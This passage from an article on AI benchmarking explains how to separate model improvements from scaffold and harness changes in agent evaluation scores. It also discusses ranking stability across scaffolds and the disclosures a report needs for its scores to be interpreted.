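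The missing score for Fable 5.2 in an adapted setup might be just as high. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% for two older Claude models in a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. But the team used the public games, ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. The result shows that a Claude-based system can score almost perfectly on those games, but it doesn't show what Fable 5.2 would score in an adapted setup.

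The adapter scores are also too close to the ceiling to rank the models. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model effect is 7.6 points in the Standard harness and 0.1 in the adapter, which gives a negative interaction of 7.5 points. The newer model may have improved just as much in the adapter, but its score there had little room to rise.

### When one of the four runs is impossible

The score most often missing is the old model's in the new scaffold, because developers withdraw old models. The other three scores still give the model effect in the old scaffold (b − a) and the scaffold effect for the new model (d − b). These two effects add up to the whole jump, with the model changed first and the scaffold second. The evaluator should state this order and say that the interaction between model and scaffold is unknown.

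Filling the gap with a similar model that is still available can give a badly wrong estimate, as results from CORE-Bench show. Suppose Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.1 before anyone ran it in Claude Code, and an evaluator had used Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation, as a stand-in. Sonnet 4 gained 17.8 points from Claude Code, so the evaluator would have predicted 69% for Opus 4.1, which actually scored 42%. The evaluator would then have estimated the model effect in Claude Code at 9 points, when it was really 36. Several stand-ins whose scores all change in the same way with the new scaffold would be better evidence than one.

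A safer method is to set a low and a high estimate for the missing score and check whether the conclusion holds under both. On ARC Prize's semi-private games, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. Nobody has published Sol's adapter score on those games. The low estimate is 7.8%, which assumes the adapter would not have helped Sol at all. The high estimate is 38.3%, Sol's score on the public games, which seem to be easier.

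| Assumed score for Sol in the adapter | Average model effect | Average scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 73 points | 18 points |
| 38.3% | 58 points | 33 points |

Under both assumptions, the new model accounts for well over half of the 91-point rise from Sol to Astra, if the official harness in July was essentially the same as the Standard harness in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the harness explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but that is a separate comparison from the rise between Sol and Astra.

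Sometimes the new model can't run in the old scaffold, perhaps because the developer has retired the interface the scaffold used. The evaluator can make a small repair to the connection if an older model, rerun in the repaired scaffold, gets the same score as before. If the old model can't use the new scaffold, for example because its context window is too small, its score there is effectively a failure. The evaluator can report that and separately test a reduced version of the scaffold that both models can use.

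Evaluators may also leave a cell empty because they can't afford the run. If they can afford only one extra run, the best choice is usually the new model in the old scaffold. That run measures what a user would gain by changing only the model, and the new model is certain to be available, whereas the old one may have been withdrawn.

### Whether the ranking survives a change of scaffold

If scaffolds shifted every model's score by the same amount, a reader who only wanted to know which model is better could ignore them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers some support for this. It tests whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict its result on all of them, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

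In one test, Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents from every scaffold but one, then predicted the results of agents in the scaffold left out. The predictions still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but the predicted scores were much less accurate. The share of variation they explained (R²) was 0.65, compared with 0.90 in the easiest test. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R² fell below zero, meaning that guessing the average score for every agent would have been more accurate. The predicted order there still correlated with the true one at above 0.90.

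These results are limited evidence about the effect of changing scaffolds. Each agent in the left-out scaffold had already attempted the chosen tasks in that scaffold, and Ndzomga used those results to predict its full score. The study therefore shows that a short test can stand in for a long one, but not that two models will keep their order when both move to a new scaffold. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each. R² fell even further, to 0.54, when Ndzomga split the agents at random, so scaffolds can't be the only reason the score predictions got worse.

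*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Its reliability score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a browsing test, where plausible values ranged from almost zero to 0.58. Changing the scaffold could therefore greatly change the ranking on Online Mind2Web, even though a subset of its tasks predicted the ranking very well.

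Overall agreement is high for CORE-Bench Hard despite the reversal of the two Opus models because scores on that leaderboard range from about 4% to 78%, and almost any scaffold will rank a very strong model above a very weak one. Those easy pairs raise the agreement figure but don't help a reader choose between two leading models.

A smaller study shows how hard it is to detect a reversal in model rankings. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet in another, and came last in a third. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to four tasks. But rerunning Sonnet in one scaffold with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks, so some of these changes in ranking are probably noise.

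The ranking of models is least trustworthy when their scores are close, when one of them was trained in one of the scaffolds, or when a scaffold removes something that only some models rely on. The ranking of scaffolds can also depend on the model, as in the GAIA comparison described earlier. Even a stable ranking doesn't help someone who needs an absolute score, such as a developer that must act once a model passes 55%.

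Ndzomga's shortcut can reduce the number of tasks needed for the four-run comparison. Keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved cut the number by 44–70% while largely preserving the agents' ranking. But agents differ most on those tasks, so a 20-point scaffold effect on them would usually be smaller on the full benchmark.

### What a report has to disclose

Readers can't do any of this if a report leaves out the setup, and most reports do. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. They could obtain the full text of 4,766, and only 18.4% of those stated when the evaluation took place. The date matters because a product can change while its name stays the same. In an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts they audited, the conclusions were about "AI" in general, although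 the study had tested particular models.

The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and had a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points. Researchers who state the date may be more careful and test newer models, or the estimated dates for the other papers may exaggerate the gap. The audit can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or setup, because nobody reran the studies.

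Even people who study this problem can struggle to separate the effects of models and scaffolds. An illustration in the audit multiplies the losses from nine weaknesses in a test, giving a measured capability of about 12% of the best attainable. Gringras and Salahshoor note beside it that four of the nine factors also include a change of model. The "scaffold" factor, for example, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

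They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which asks for such things as the exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling settings. A report that claims progress from one score to another needs to give these details for both scores, along with the budget, the task set and the grading. The cases above show how much each can matter:

| What to disclose | What can go wrong without it |
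|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | Two scores under one product name may belong to different models |
| Reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness |
| Scaffold version, prompts, tools and what it keeps between steps | Opus 4.5 scored 42% or 78% on CORE-Bench Hard |
| Budget, attempts and the rule for choosing among them | Zeng and colleagues' 99% kept the better of two results on low-scoring games |
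| Task set and any exclusions | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones |
| Grader version, and which runs it covered | Regrading one run took it from 78% to 95% |
| Who tuned the scaffold, for which model and on which tasks | A rival model may have had much less help |

The report should also include the result of every task in every run. An outsider can then regrade the answers, compare the systems task by task and calculate the uncertainty, even after the old model is no longer available. Kapoor notes that most reports of model evaluations don't even name the scaffold. Until they do, when a company says its new model doubled a score, the cause could be a better model, a better scaffold or a more lenient grader.

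### Questions to ask about a headline score

1. What earlier score is the new one being compared with, and did both use the same tasks and grader? If not, the size of the jump means little.
2. Did the scaffold, tools, reasoning setting or budget change along with the model?
3. Has anyone run the new model in the old scaffold? That score shows what the model adds on its own.
4. Has anyone run the old model in the new scaffold? If it gains as much as the new one did, the scaffold deserves the credit, and users of the old model can have the gain too.
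5. Would an unchanged rerun move the score by a similar amount?
6. Does the setup match the reader's purpose?
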